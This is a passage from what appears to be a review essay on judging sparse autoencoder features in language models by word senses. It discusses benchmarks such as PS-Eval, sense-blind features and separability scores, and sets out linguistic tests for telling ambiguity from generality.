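| Different strongest features | 33 (false negatives) | 211 (true negatives) |

Recall is 523/556, or 0.94, and accuracy is (523 + 211)/1,112, or 0.66. Specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different strongest features, is only 211/556, or 0.38. In the other 62% of those pairs, the same feature was strongest for both meanings.

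Open SAEs for two other models did worse. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest feature that also have the same meaning. The last row is for an imaginary SAE with exactly one feature for each written word.

| SAE | Same feature, same meaning | Same feature, different meanings | Accuracy | F1 |
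|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| One feature per written word | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

For Pythia and Gemma, the strongest feature changed about as often when a word's meaning stayed the same as when it changed. Their F1 scores are also below 0.67, the score of the imaginary SAE that ignores meaning completely, so 0.67 is the real baseline on this test.

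### Activation functions and depth

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs to compare activation functions, the rules that decide which features stay active. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. ReLU had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. The table gives one version of each, for layer 4 of GPT-2 small. The third column is calculated from the published scores.

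| Function | Same feature, same meaning | Same feature, different meanings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 90% | 47% | 0.762 |
| JumpReLU (threshold 0.001) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.667 |
| TopK (k = 384) | 62% | 27% | 0.655 |

JumpReLU ranks second even though it doesn't distinguish meanings. Its strongest feature hardly ever changed, so it scored the same as a model with one feature per written word would. TopK ranks lower but did respond to changes of meaning, and its accuracy is much higher than JumpReLU's (0.67 against 0.50). TopK's accuracy is harder to compare with ReLU's, because ReLU's F1 and recall imply an accuracy of 0.72 but another of the paper's tables gives 0.66.

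Accuracy at layer 4 rose from 0.60 with a dictionary of about 6,000 features to 0.67 with about 49,000, and then levelled off.

Specificity rose in deeper layers, starting around the sixth of GPT-2's twelve. It was also higher for the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, than for the other parts of each layer. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model separates a word's meanings gradually and that attention contributes to this. Specificity alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it is plausible because a model needs the surrounding words to choose a meaning. As they point out, an SAE that activated features at random would almost never have the same strongest feature twice, so its specificity would be nearly 1. The attention output also had a lower F1, so its higher specificity may only mean that its strongest feature was less stable.

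### What the strongest feature leaves out

Several features are active at once, but PS-Eval checks only the strongest. If the strongest feature responds to the written word and the second strongest responds to its meaning, the test records a failure even though the SAE has separated the meanings.

PS-Eval can also record a success for the wrong reason. Minegishi and colleagues took some of the strongest features and listed the tokens each one makes more likely. For "space", the lists fit each sense. The list for a sentence about astronauts included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and the list for one about a gap between teeth included "occupied" and "vacated". For "ball" in the sense of a dance, however, the list began with "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". The feature seems to respond to the letters rather than to the meaning. PS-Eval still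 counts the pair as a success, because a different feature was strongest when "ball" meant something that rolls.

Scores also depend on how finely the answer key divides meanings. The key gives an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth the same label. An SAE with separate features for clearings and gaps would lose marks for a distinction that some dictionaries make.

Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and SAEs trained on the Word-in-Context sentences themselves. SAEs trained on general web text had higher recall and lower precision, so they were less likely to switch to different features when a word's meaning changed.

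### Shared word or shared meaning?

Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much of the overlap in a model's activity between two sentences comes from a shared written word and how much from a shared meaning. They took sentences for 407 nouns and verbs from the sense-tagged SemCor texts and chose two clearly different senses of each word. They compared sentences in four combinations, illustrated here with invented examples.

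| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "The bank approved the loan" / "She opened an account at the bank" | "The bank approved the loan" / "We fished from the bank" |
| Different word | "The bank approved the loan" / "The lender raised its rates" | "The bank approved the loan" / "The dancer bowed" |

For each pair, they compared neuron activations at the target word using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs that shared a word had more similar activations than pairs that shared a meaning.

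They summarise the difference as the lexical contribution ratio:

R = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₃ − S₄)

S₁ is the average similarity for the same word with different meanings, and S₂ for different words with the same meaning. S₃ is the average when word and meaning are both the same, and S₄ when both differ.

Suppose S₄ is 0.15, a shared word adds 0.30 and a shared meaning adds 0.10. Then S₁ is 0.45, S₂ is 0.25 and S₃ is 0.55, so R = (0.45 − 0.25)/(0.55 − 0.15) = 0.50. R's name is slightly misleading, because the shared word here contributes 0.30 of the total increase of 0.40, or 75%. If the two contributions add up, the word's share is (1 + R)/2. An R of 0 means word and meaning contribute equally, and a negative R means meaning contributes more.

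In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, S₁ averaged 0.117 and S₂ averaged 0.076, so the reported R of 0.45 implies that S₃ − S₄ was only about 0.09. Ait Hou and Hwa justify adding the contributions by noting that the interaction between word and meaning was below 0.04 in every model. But 0.04 would be a large interaction on a range of 0.09, so the LLaMA-2-70B result supports the order of the conditions better than the exact ratio.

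The order seems solid, since it also held in Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns in the three models tested on them. But two aspects of the design favour a word's written form over its meaning. First, "bank" is exactly the same word in two sentences, whereas synonyms seldom have exactly the same meaning. Second, most of the models process text from left to right, so at "bank" in "The bank was muddy" they have not yet reached "muddy", which settles the meaning. Missing context is probably only part of the explanation, since R was also positive throughout BERT and ELECTRA, which process the whole sentence at once.

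A model starts with the same numbers for a token wherever it appears, so much of this overlap may be left over from the input. R was between 0.71 and 0.89 when calculated on those starting numbers. Ait Hou and Hwa stress that R was higher in the first layer of the left-to-right models than at the start, but in GPT-2 the difference was small (0.735 against 0.713), and R fell below its starting value by the second layer.

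They also report that removing 50 directions associated with word form reverses the gap between S₁ and S₂. But in their table S₁ rises and S₂ falls, which would widen the gap, so this result needs checking before anyone uses it to correct a measurement.

### SAE features that ignore the sense

Ait Hou and Hwa next counted SAE features that do not separate a word's two senses. They called a feature active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. To compare the senses they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

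d = |average activation in sense A − average activation in sense B| / pooled standard deviation

A feature is "sense-blind" if it fires for both senses and d is below 0.5. In GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the active features were sense-blind, depending on the layer. In Pythia-410M, the range was 19% to 36%. Increasing GPT-2's dictionary from about 32,000 features to 128,000 made little difference.

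A different training method may do more to separate word senses. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes one feature in an ordinary SAE that combined edible cookies with browser cookies, and another that combined the "too" of "too hot" with the "too" of "me too". An SAE trained with a penalty for features that can be broken down into others had separate features for these senses. One feature for the software Adobe Flash was rarely active but had the best fuzzing score in its group. These are selected cases, so they show that such splits can happen but not how often.

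Some sense-blind features are also working as they should, since a feature for plural nouns ought to be active on "banks" in both senses. To show that a feature responds to a particular written word, a researcher must also find it inactive on other words. Ait Hou and Hwa did this for neurons. Without using the sense labels, they selected neurons that were reliably active on one word and distinctly less active on others, and 67% of these were sense-blind. They did not set this requirement when counting SAE features, so 18% to 36% is an upper limit on the share that respond only to word form.

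### Feature 5132

Ait Hou and Hwa's main example of a sense-blind SAE feature is number 5132 in a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2. It failed to separate the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick", "dance" and "cell". Its automatic label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", yet it is active on 47.5% of inputs. They reasonably conclude that the label is wrong, but their further conclusion that the feature encodes lexical form doesn't follow. "Foot" and "church" have no written form in common, and a feature that is active on both words, and on nearly half of all inputs, does not identify either one.

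A feature unrelated to words could produce a similar count. Suppose a feature fired at random in 47.5% of sentences, always with the same strength. With ten sentences per sense, about the average in this study, for about 53% of words it would both fire in more than 30% of the sentences for each sense and have a d below 0.5. That is about 217 of the 407 words, compared with the 232 that Ait Hou and Hwa found.

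Other research suggests that such a feature might be tracking position in the text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared several SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small and found that the same two features were always the most frequently active. One became more active later in a text and was on for about 40% of tokens, while the other became more active earlier and was on for about 35%. There is no reason to expect either feature to distinguish two senses of "bank".

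In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. Some tracked position in a sentence, paragraph or text. Others tracked part of speech, affected how certain the model was about the next token, or promoted tokens with a particular first letter. Still others seemed to track the topic of the current passage, so their meaning changed from text to text.

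Many of these features came in pairs with opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains why. An SAE activation usually cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. This fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that such features are never active more than half the time. Feature 5132, which is active 47.5% of the time, could be one half of such a pair, but we would still not know what the quantity is.

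The feature's Neuronpedia page does not settle the question. It gives the same density, 47.488%, but lists no activating excerpts. The tokens the feature promotes, such as "Merit", "largeDownload" and "Rohingya", have no obvious connection with one another or with the label. Plotting the feature's activation against position in the text would be a simple first check.

### Does a small difference prove indifference?

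Even for features that are active less often, a d below 0.5 does not show that a feature ignores the sense. Ait Hou and Hwa had 5 to 15 sentences per sense. With ten per sense, a measured d of 0 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to 0.9, if d is signed to show which sense has the higher average. If the true d were 0.8, conventionally considered large, the measured d would be below 0.5 about a quarter of the time.

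A researcher can conclude that the difference is small only if the whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. That takes at least 31 sentences per sense, even if the measured difference is zero. A better report would sort features into those that clearly separate the senses, those that clearly do not, and those with too few sentences to tell.

Ait Hou and Hwa also trained a simple classifier to identify a word's sense from groups of neurons. It was right 91% of the time with neurons that had a d above 2, 69% with random neurons and 42% with sense-blind ones. Accuracy at identifying the written word was about 85% for all the groups. The neurons were chosen by their response to the senses, which favours this result, but the result still suggests that the sense-blind neurons carry information about the word and little about its sense. A similar test on SAE features would be more informative than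 d alone.

### Scoring separation by topic and part of speech

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared whole distributions of a feature's activations because a single average can hide differences between them. Their labels were parts of speech, types of named entity, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. The part-of-speech data come from a word sense disambiguation dataset, but the researchers did not test senses.

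They first took the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation for each label and measured how many appeared in every list. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and 18% among the features of an SAE. But a feature can be active for two labels at clearly different strengths, and this count would miss the difference. They therefore defined a separability score:

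D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

Here fᵢ is the distribution of a feature's activations on text with label i, k is the number of labels, and M is the average of the k distributions. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

A feature that is either on or off might be on for 80% of nouns and 20% of verbs. Averaged over the two labels, it is on half the time, so H(M) is 1 bit. The distribution for each label has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so D = √(1 − 0.72), or about 0.53. If the feature were on for 60% of nouns and 40% of verbs, D would be 0.17.

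The table gives the average score over all the neurons or features in a layer.

| | Part of speech | News topic | Emotion | Encyclopedia category | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE with 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
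| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version), neurons | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version), SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

The SAE features scored higher on every dataset. For a given dictionary size, SAEs with fewer features active at a time also scored higher. Fereidouni and colleagues take this as evidence that sparsity makes features more distinct.

Part of the increase may come from the way the score treats rare features. A feature scores 1 if all its activations fall under one label, so a feature active on only one text gets a perfect score whatever it responds to. If there are four equally common topics, a feature active on two random texts gets a perfect score a quarter of the time. SAEs have many rarely active features, while the model's own neurons are active on every input. Shuffling the labels among the texts and recalculating the scores would show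 how much of the increase comes from rarity.

The labels can also be too simple. A news story about Microsoft and Dell winning an Air Force software contract is labelled "business". Three neurons and features that separate news topics well responded to it at levels typical of business stories, though shifted towards their usual response to science and technology. Fereidouni and colleagues describe this as polysemantic encoding, but the story is about both topics, so the shift may be accurate and the single label incomplete.

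*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) criticises separability scores for depending on outside labels and proposes a measure without them. Without labels, however, a researcher cannot check a feature against a distinction that people have already drawn. Separability scores would also work with a word's senses as the labels.

### The changing meaning of *indigène*

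Researchers can also use SAE features to explore meanings that nobody has labelled. In *Disentangling language change*, Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues (2025) traced the French word *indigène* ("indigenous" or "native") through 210,305 sentences published between 1825 and 1950. They expected botanical and zoological uses to be prominent early on, and ethnic, legal and military uses to increase as France built a separate legal regime for its colonial subjects.

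They ran every sentence through CamemBERT, a French language model, and trained SAEs only on its activations at *indigène* or the plural *indigènes*. Because the written form is almost the same in every sentence, it cannot explain why a feature is active in some sentences and not others. This avoids the main difficulty that Ait Hou and Hwa raise.

GPT-4o described each feature from five sentences with the strongest activations and five with no activation. GPT-4o-mini then tested the description on three active and three inactive sentences. In the best SAE, 281 of 4,096 features (6.9%) passed a strict threshold. A judge guessing yes or no at random would get all six sentences right once in 64 attempts, which would produce about 64 passes. The 281 is well above that, but a fair number of those features could still have passed by chance.

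The five features that changed most in frequency fitted the researchers' expectations. Botanical and agricultural features became less frequent after 1875, while those for colonial administration and law became more frequent. Choosing the largest changes makes a trend look stronger than it is, so Matthews and colleagues also checked every feature with "plant" in its description. All of these declined or stayed rare. The researchers had not expected a feature for locally produced sugar. French writers called beet sugar *indigène* to distinguish it from sugar grown abroad.

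The features are not a list of senses. Several are near duplicates, such as "Indigenous plants, specific botanical context" and "Native plants, detailed botanical descriptions". Others differ in subject more than in sense. Priests in Chinese missions and soldiers with colonial pensions can both be *indigène* in the sense of "native". The trends may partly reflect which books were published and digitised, because more books on colonial law would make the legal features more frequent even if the word's meaning stayed the same. Annotators could connect the features with senses by labelling a few hundred of the sentences by sense and checking which features separate the labels.

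### Features that sense labels cannot test

Sense labels are most useful for features tied to particular words, because they provide sentences in which the word stays the same and the meaning changes. But sentences about lenders usually contain other financial words, so a feature for financial text in general would separate the lending and riverside senses of "bank" without responding to the word at all. Sentences whose topic suggests the wrong sense would help, such as "The accountants ate lunch on the bank of the canal". A feature for the lending sense should be inactive on "bank" there, while a feature for financial text might still be active.

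Sense labels are of little use for judging explanations of features that represent syntax, style or topic. A feature for the subject of a sentence should respond the same way to both senses of "bank", and so should a feature for formal writing. A sense test therefore can't show whether "subject of a sentence" or "formal writing" is a good explanation. Researchers instead need texts with labels for grammar or genre, such as the news topics that Fereidouni and colleagues used.

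Sense-labelled texts have limited coverage even for words. Only 407 nouns and verbs met Ait Hou and Hwa's requirements. SemCor contains English text from the early 1960s, so it cannot test a feature for Korean or for HTTP requests. Some features that SemCor cannot test need no annotators, because a program can check for Korean characters, as it can for Arabic script, or count a token's position.

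## How do linguists tell several senses from one general sense?

Before anyone can label a word's senses, someone has to decide how many it has, and linguists have devised tests for this. "Bank" is ambiguous because a lender and the side of a river are separate meanings. "Cousin" has a single meaning that covers both male and female cousins. Linguists call a word like "cousin" general, unspecified or vague. The last term is confusing because "vague" can also describe words whose boundaries are blurred, such as "red" and "orange".

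Linguists need tests because anyone can divide the uses of a general word into groups, even when the word has only one sense. Zwicky and Sadock (1975), in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, point out that "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" could describe an older or a younger sister, newly appointed or long in office, left-handed or right-handed. These possibilities don't make the sentence ambiguous. Similarly, "She wore a sweater" doesn't have separate meanings for white and coloured sweaters just because a speaker can add "white". Likewise, a judge who sorts a feature's excerpts into two piles has shown only that the excerpts differ, not that the feature has two senses.

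### The truth test

The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that a word is ambiguous if it can be clearly true and clearly false of the same thing. Geeraerts illustrates this with "port" in *Sense individuation*. Someone can truthfully say that a bottle of Sandeman is a port but not a port, meaning that it is a wine and not a harbour. By contrast, "She is my cousin but she is not my cousin" is a contradiction, even if the speaker is thinking of male cousins the second time.

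The test is especially useful when one meaning is a narrower version of another. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one. Zwicky and Sadock accept "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch", which asserts the broad meaning and denies the narrow one. They reject "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness", so "lion" has no separate meaning for males.

Speakers don't always find the results clear. Tuggy (1993), in *Ambiguity, polysemy, and vagueness*, thinks "This is the bank but it's not the bank" sounds unnatural, although the meanings of "bank" are as separate as any. He could say that someone swabbing iodine onto skin is painting but not really painting, but he would only mean that this isn't typical painting.

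This test does not work on a feature, because it requires a word that a speaker can both assert and deny of the same thing. A feature has only one activation at each token. If it is active on "bank" in one sentence and inactive on "bank" in another, those are observations of two different situations. The test can still reveal ambiguity in an explanation's wording. If an excerpt can truthfully be described as "about banks but not about banks", the explanation "banks" needs rewording, regardless of how many things the feature responds to.

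### Identity tests and crossed readings

One test uses a sentence in which a word appears once but applies twice. In Kilgarriff's example "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes", "so did" stands for "arrived with a pike", and "pike" must have the same meaning for both women. They may both have brought fish, or both have brought medieval weapons, but one can't have brought a fish and the other a weapon. Linguists call that mixed interpretation a crossed reading, and its absence suggests that "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" allows a crossed reading, with one left hand and one right, so "hand" has a general sense that covers both.

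Forcing a crossed reading on an ambiguous word, so that it takes two senses at once, produces zeugma, an oddity that speakers usually hear as a joke. In Zwicky and Sadock's example, "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches", each man could have bolted his food or thrown it to the ground. If "tossed down" had one general sense covering both actions, the sentence would have four interpretations, including the two in which the men did different things. Unless it is read as a joke, it has only the two in which they did the same thing.

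The test fails when one meaning contains the other. In "I saw a dog, and so did Harold", a crossed reading would be that I saw a male dog and Harold saw a dog of either sex. Whenever that is true, we also both saw dogs in the broad sense. No situation makes only the crossed reading true, so the test makes every such word look general.

Kilgarriff adds several practical objections. Both uses have to fit the same grammar. "Mary ate, and John, the apple" fails because of its syntax, so its failure isn't evidence about the meaning of "eat". An investigator who tries harder to invent a suitable context will also find more crossed readings. Kilgarriff found no careful studies of whether different speakers give the same answers. He also doubts that the tests help where intuition is unclear, as in "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry", when one bought plants and the other food.

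The crossed-readings test does not transfer to features, because it relies on grammar that makes one occurrence of a word serve two uses, and no construction does this for an activation. A researcher can run the "pike" sentence through a model and record a feature's activation at "pike", but the sentence does not repeat the word for Agnes, so there is no second activation at "pike" to record. For many features, nobody could even write the test sentence. For example, "circle back" and "forced to retreat" activate the same feature but share no word that could serve for both.

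Zwicky and Sadock also describe a substitution test, which is easier to adapt. "He cooked her goose" can mean that he prepared a bird or that he ruined her. Replacing "goose" with "swan" leaves only the first meaning, which suggests that the second belongs to an idiom. A researcher can likewise replace a word in an activating excerpt and run the model again. If a feature is active on "bank" in both senses, but inactive when "lender" replaces it in one sentence and "shore" in the other, the feature probably responds to the written word.

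### The definition test

The definition test goes back to Aristotle. A word has one meaning if a single definition covers all its uses and is still specific enough to set it apart from other words. "Sweet fortified wine from Portugal" covers both vintage and blended port, so Geeraerts does not count these as separate meanings. A definition that also covered harbours would have to be something as general as "thing", which fits almost every other noun too, so "port" needs at least two definitions.

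Researchers can apply this test to features by looking for one description that fits the excerpts on which a feature is active and excludes those on which it is inactive. Features are easier to test than words in one respect, because researchers can measure a feature's response to new text written to fit the description, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons.

The test needs some restriction on the word "or". Otherwise "a lender or the side of a river" would cover the uses of "bank" exactly, and no word would be ambiguous. But a ban on "or" makes the result depend on the language's vocabulary. Tuggy defines "aunt" as "parent's sister", but a language with no word for "parent" would need "mother's or father's sister". Similarly, a feature could respond to one property that English has no word for, and its best explanation would look like a list. A list in an explanation is therefore weak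 evidence that the feature has several senses.

*Towards a cognitive analysis of polysemy, ambiguity, and vagueness* (2008) calls the definition test unreliable but defends the truth and identity tests within limits. This is awkward for interpretability researchers, because the definition test is the only one of the three they can apply to a feature.

### Why the tests disagree

Geeraerts (1993), in *Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries*, argues that the three kinds of test can contradict one another, and that each can give different results in different contexts. The table shows how many meanings of "bank" each test gives, based on the usual judgements.

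| Word | Readings compared | Truth test | Identity test | Definition test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | lender / riverside | Two | Two | Two |
| aunt | mother's sister / father's sister | One | One | One |
| dog | any canine / male canine | Two | One | One |
| paint | paint a portrait / paint stripes on a road | Unclear | Two | One |

The tests disagree partly because they use different evidence. The truth test depends on whether two readings feel dissimilar, the identity test on how a sentence sounds, and the definition test on what a word's referents have in common.

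The verb "paint" also shows how much context matters. Tuggy lists twelve uses of it, from painting a portrait in oils to applying make-up. All involve putting a coloured substance on a surface, so one definition could cover them. "I have been painting and so has Jane" sounds normal if one person painted a landscape in watercolours and the other a portrait in oils. It sounds odd if one of them painted the outside of a house, and comical if one painted stripes on a road.

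These judgements depend on the sentence used. If Jane paints murals for a living and the speaker paints plain walls, "I am a painter and so is Jane" sounds facetious, because the noun draws attention to skill and profession. But "When I paint, I aim for an even coat, and so does Jane" works for almost any two kinds of painting.

Geeraerts collects similar cases from other linguists. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd because it describes both the ideas and the physical paper. "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking though yellowed with age" also describes both, yet sounds natural. "The newspaper has decided to change its size" uses "newspaper" for both a company and its product. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, discusses this as copredication, where one use of a noun such as "book" takes descriptions that seem to require different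 senses.

The linguist Alan Cruse wrote a series of sentences that each name two things John likes. The first pairs blondes with racehorses, the second pairs racehorses with fast cars, and the rest continue through clothes, aftershave and port to marshmallows. Each sentence sounds natural. If that proved that "like" had the same sense for both objects in a sentence, the word would have one sense throughout the series. But "John likes blondes and marshmallows" sounds awkward, which should mean that "like" has two senses. Cruse concluded that it is meaningless to ask how many senses "like" has.

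### A scale from ambiguity to generality

Tuggy treats ambiguity and generality as the two ends of a scale. A word's position depends on how firmly its specific meanings and its general meaning are established in speakers' minds, and on how much detail the general meaning leaves out. "Bank" is near the ambiguous end because both of its specific meanings are well established and the closest they come to a shared meaning is "thing". "Aunt" is near the general end because "parent's sister" is much better established than the two specific meanings. "Paint" lies between them because artistic painting, practical painting and the general idea of applying colour are all familiar.

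This model explains the effect of context, since a sentence can bring either the general meaning or the differences to mind. It also allows for gradual change, as with the legal and grammatical meanings of "sentence", which were once connected but now make a pun when used together. Dictionaries have to divide such words somewhere. Webster's New Collegiate gives the noun and verb "paint" separate entries, while the American Heritage Dictionary gives them one. Tuggy doubts that anyone would call one dictionary right and the other wrong.

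Some experimental results are consistent with a scale between several senses and one general sense. Kilgarriff describes a 1992 study by Williams that used priming, the tendency to recognise a word faster after a related one. Williams tested "firm", whose central meaning is "solid" and less central meaning is "strict". "Firm" helped people recognise words related to "solid" even when the context favoured "strict", but it did not help with words related to "strict" when the context favoured "solid". We would not obviously expect this asymmetry if "firm" had either two independent senses or one general sense. Kilgarriff thinks such experiments have potential, but that their results vary too much to settle how many senses each of a large number of words has.

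*Contextual modulation of language comprehension in a dynamic neural model* (Stern and Piñango, 2024) places the readings of "have" on two continuous dimensions: how connected two things are, and how much one controls the other. "The oak tree has a thick trunk" is high on connection and low on control, while "The oak tree has a motorcycle", meaning one is parked nearby, is low on both. Stern and Piñango cite an earlier experiment in which people found the motorcycle sentence more acceptable after reading about a pine tree with a car next to it than after reading about a pine tree with big branches. They acknowledge that a set of separate senses, plus random variation in people's responses, could also explain this result. They rely more on the many intermediate readings of "have", and on a Marathi word whose main use shifted over about 200 years from nearness to ownership to the relation between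 a whole and its parts.

*Towards a cognitive analysis* replies to the sceptics that inconsistent tests don't disprove the distinction. The mind may store some meanings separately and others together, even if speakers' judgements about sentences are a poor guide to which. This argument is sound, but it leaves linguists without a reliable way to classify the difficult words. Researchers can measure a feature's activations without asking speakers for judgements, which removes one source of error. They may still not find a definite number of meanings, because a feature's responses may be related as loosely as the uses of "paint".

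### One abstract meaning for each word?

In *On Monosemy*, Ruhl (1989) starts by presuming that every word has a single, highly abstract meaning. He accepts several senses or an idiom only after a long search for one meaning has failed. He argues that some supposed meanings of verbs such as "bear", "hit", "kick" and "slap" come from context or knowledge of the world.

Context can explain some of the differences in how a word is understood. Kilgarriff contrasts oiling a bike, drying off a bike and a bike that goes like the wind. These phrases draw attention to the bike's mechanical parts, its frame and saddle, and its motion, respectively, but nobody would list three senses of "bike". Ruhl's approach applies the same reasoning to words for which dictionaries list many senses.

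Ruhl recognised the main objection himself. *Against monosemy pt 4* (2018) quotes him calling his analysis "too easy", because with enough imagination he could make the words of any puzzling expression seem to fit. He could not explain why English uses "bear out" and not something else, and he thought that explaining it would take a full study of English verbs and prepositions.

Emerson also points out that a single meaning must not extend to cases in which speakers wouldn't use the word. Suppose a linguist defined "bear" as "support or carry in some way". This covers bearing a load and perhaps bearing pain, but it also covers carrying shopping home, which people rarely call "bearing". The definition needs more detail to exclude the shopping, but with that detail it may no longer cover all the uses of "bear". Hogeweg and Vicente, in *On the nature of the lexicon*, likewise find it far from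 clear what constraints such thin meanings could consist of.

Even if all of a word's readings could be derived from one basic meaning, that would not settle how many senses the word has. Geeraerts points out that "a cup of" normally precedes the name of a liquid, so a listener who knows that "chocolate" is a solid food could work out that "a cup of chocolate" is a drink. The drink is still a different reading from the food, whether people remember it or work it out each time.

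Researchers already follow half of Ruhl's method when they ask an explainer model for a single description of each feature. They haven't set a point at which that search counts as a failure and they consider several descriptions instead. Ruhl's problem with thin meanings is easier to detect in features than in words, because a researcher can check how much of the text that fits an explanation activates the feature. Ruhl concluded that he couldn't analyse a word in isolation from related words, and McCann's discrimination scoring applies the same principle to a feature and its neighbours.

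### Senses made for a purpose

In Kilgarriff's view, senses are groups that someone has sorted a word's uses into for a purpose, and without a purpose there are no senses. He therefore gives up the search for a correct number of senses, since no single list can be right for every purpose. Around 1990, for instance, some British clubbers used "handbag" for a genre of dance music. A general dictionary can leave out this rare use, but a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would need it.

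Whether a general sense is worth listing can also depend on what the list is for. "Sanction" usually means either a punishment or an endorsement. Kilgarriff cites a sentence that describes religion as an engine of "vindication, enforcement, sanction, and perpetuation". Neither meaning fits better there, and readers apparently take the word to mean something like "control". Because such uses are so rare, he sees no reason to add that sense to a dictionary.

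Some divisions between senses seem to hold whatever the purpose, most clearly for homonyms such as "pike", whose meanings are unrelated. Kilgarriff accepts that almost anyone with reason to pay attention to a sentence about a pike needs to know whether it is a fish or a weapon. The exceptions are tasks that ignore meaning, such as checking spelling. Because nearly every purpose calls for this division, the purpose explains little, and a better explanation is that the two groups of uses have almost nothing in common. Kilgarriff's account allows for this, because he expects some words' uses to form entirely separate groups. His argument is more persuasive for words like "paint", whose uses overlap and could reasonably be divided in several places.

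Researchers who explain features can also ask what a division is for. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" in both senses. A researcher who wants to stop a model from discussing lenders needs to know that switching off the feature could also affect text about rivers. Another who is counting features that respond to a single written word can record "the word *bank*". Bricken and colleagues' neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is more like "pike", since it is hard to think of a use for an explanation that groups all four together.

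A division may be useful even if the model doesn't make it. Separating lenders from rivers helps the first researcher predict side effects, but the feature may do the same thing in the model for both kinds of "bank".

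## Does a feature have several senses or one abstract sense?

Separating the lender and river senses of "bank" can be useful to a researcher whether or not a feature separates them. Researchers can test whether the feature does so by running the model on new sentences, but only if the competing explanations make different predictions about those sentences.

### Four hypotheses for one set of excerpts

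Suppose a feature is active on "edge" in four excerpts: "gulls gathered at the water's edge", "weed lay along the edge of the beach", "she wrote at the edge of the page" and "an inch from the paper's edge". The first two are about shorelines and the last two about page margins. At least four hypotheses about the feature fit these excerpts.

| Hypothesis | Explanation | Prediction for new text |
|---|---|---|
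| One abstract sense | "edges" | Active on the rims of cups and the borders of forests as well |
| Several senses | "shorelines; page margins" | Active on new shorelines and margins, but on few other edges |
| One word form | "the word *edge*" | Active on "a slight edge over their rivals", inactive on "shoreline" |
| Gradual spread | "shorelines and, more weakly, things like them" | Activation falls steadily as examples become less typical, with no clear gap |

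The feature that Templeton and colleagues label "transit infrastructure" may have a gradual spread. It activates strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and weakly on text such as mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues suggest that such weak activations might occur because the model is less confident that the concept is present, because the examples are less central to it, or because the SAE separated the features imperfectly.

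Ordinary scores do little to distinguish the four hypotheses, because few random excerpts mention edges of any kind. Even detection tests, which deliberately include excerpts that activate the feature, can be too easy to pass.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If half the active excerpts in a detection test mention Socrates and the other half mention Los Angeles, a judge given the explanation "mentions of Socrates" will accept only the Socrates excerpts and reject all the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. This is about the median that Paulo and colleagues found for SAE explanations, so an explanation can miss one of two senses and still get a typical score.

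### What counts as one concept?

The answer depends partly on which concepts a researcher starts with. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) defines polysemanticity by how far a feature's direction spreads over a set of known concepts. This works for artificial data, where the researchers choose the concepts. A feature for edges in general counts as monosemantic if the set contains "edge", but as polysemantic if the set instead contains "shoreline", "page margin" and "cliff top".

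Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so Zhang and Wang treat tests of explanations as evidence that depends on the chosen granularity, the test texts, the explainer and the judge. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on such a list. For example, whether the feature is active on the rim of a cup is a fact about the model, even if researchers disagree about what to call the result.

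### Five descriptions for every feature

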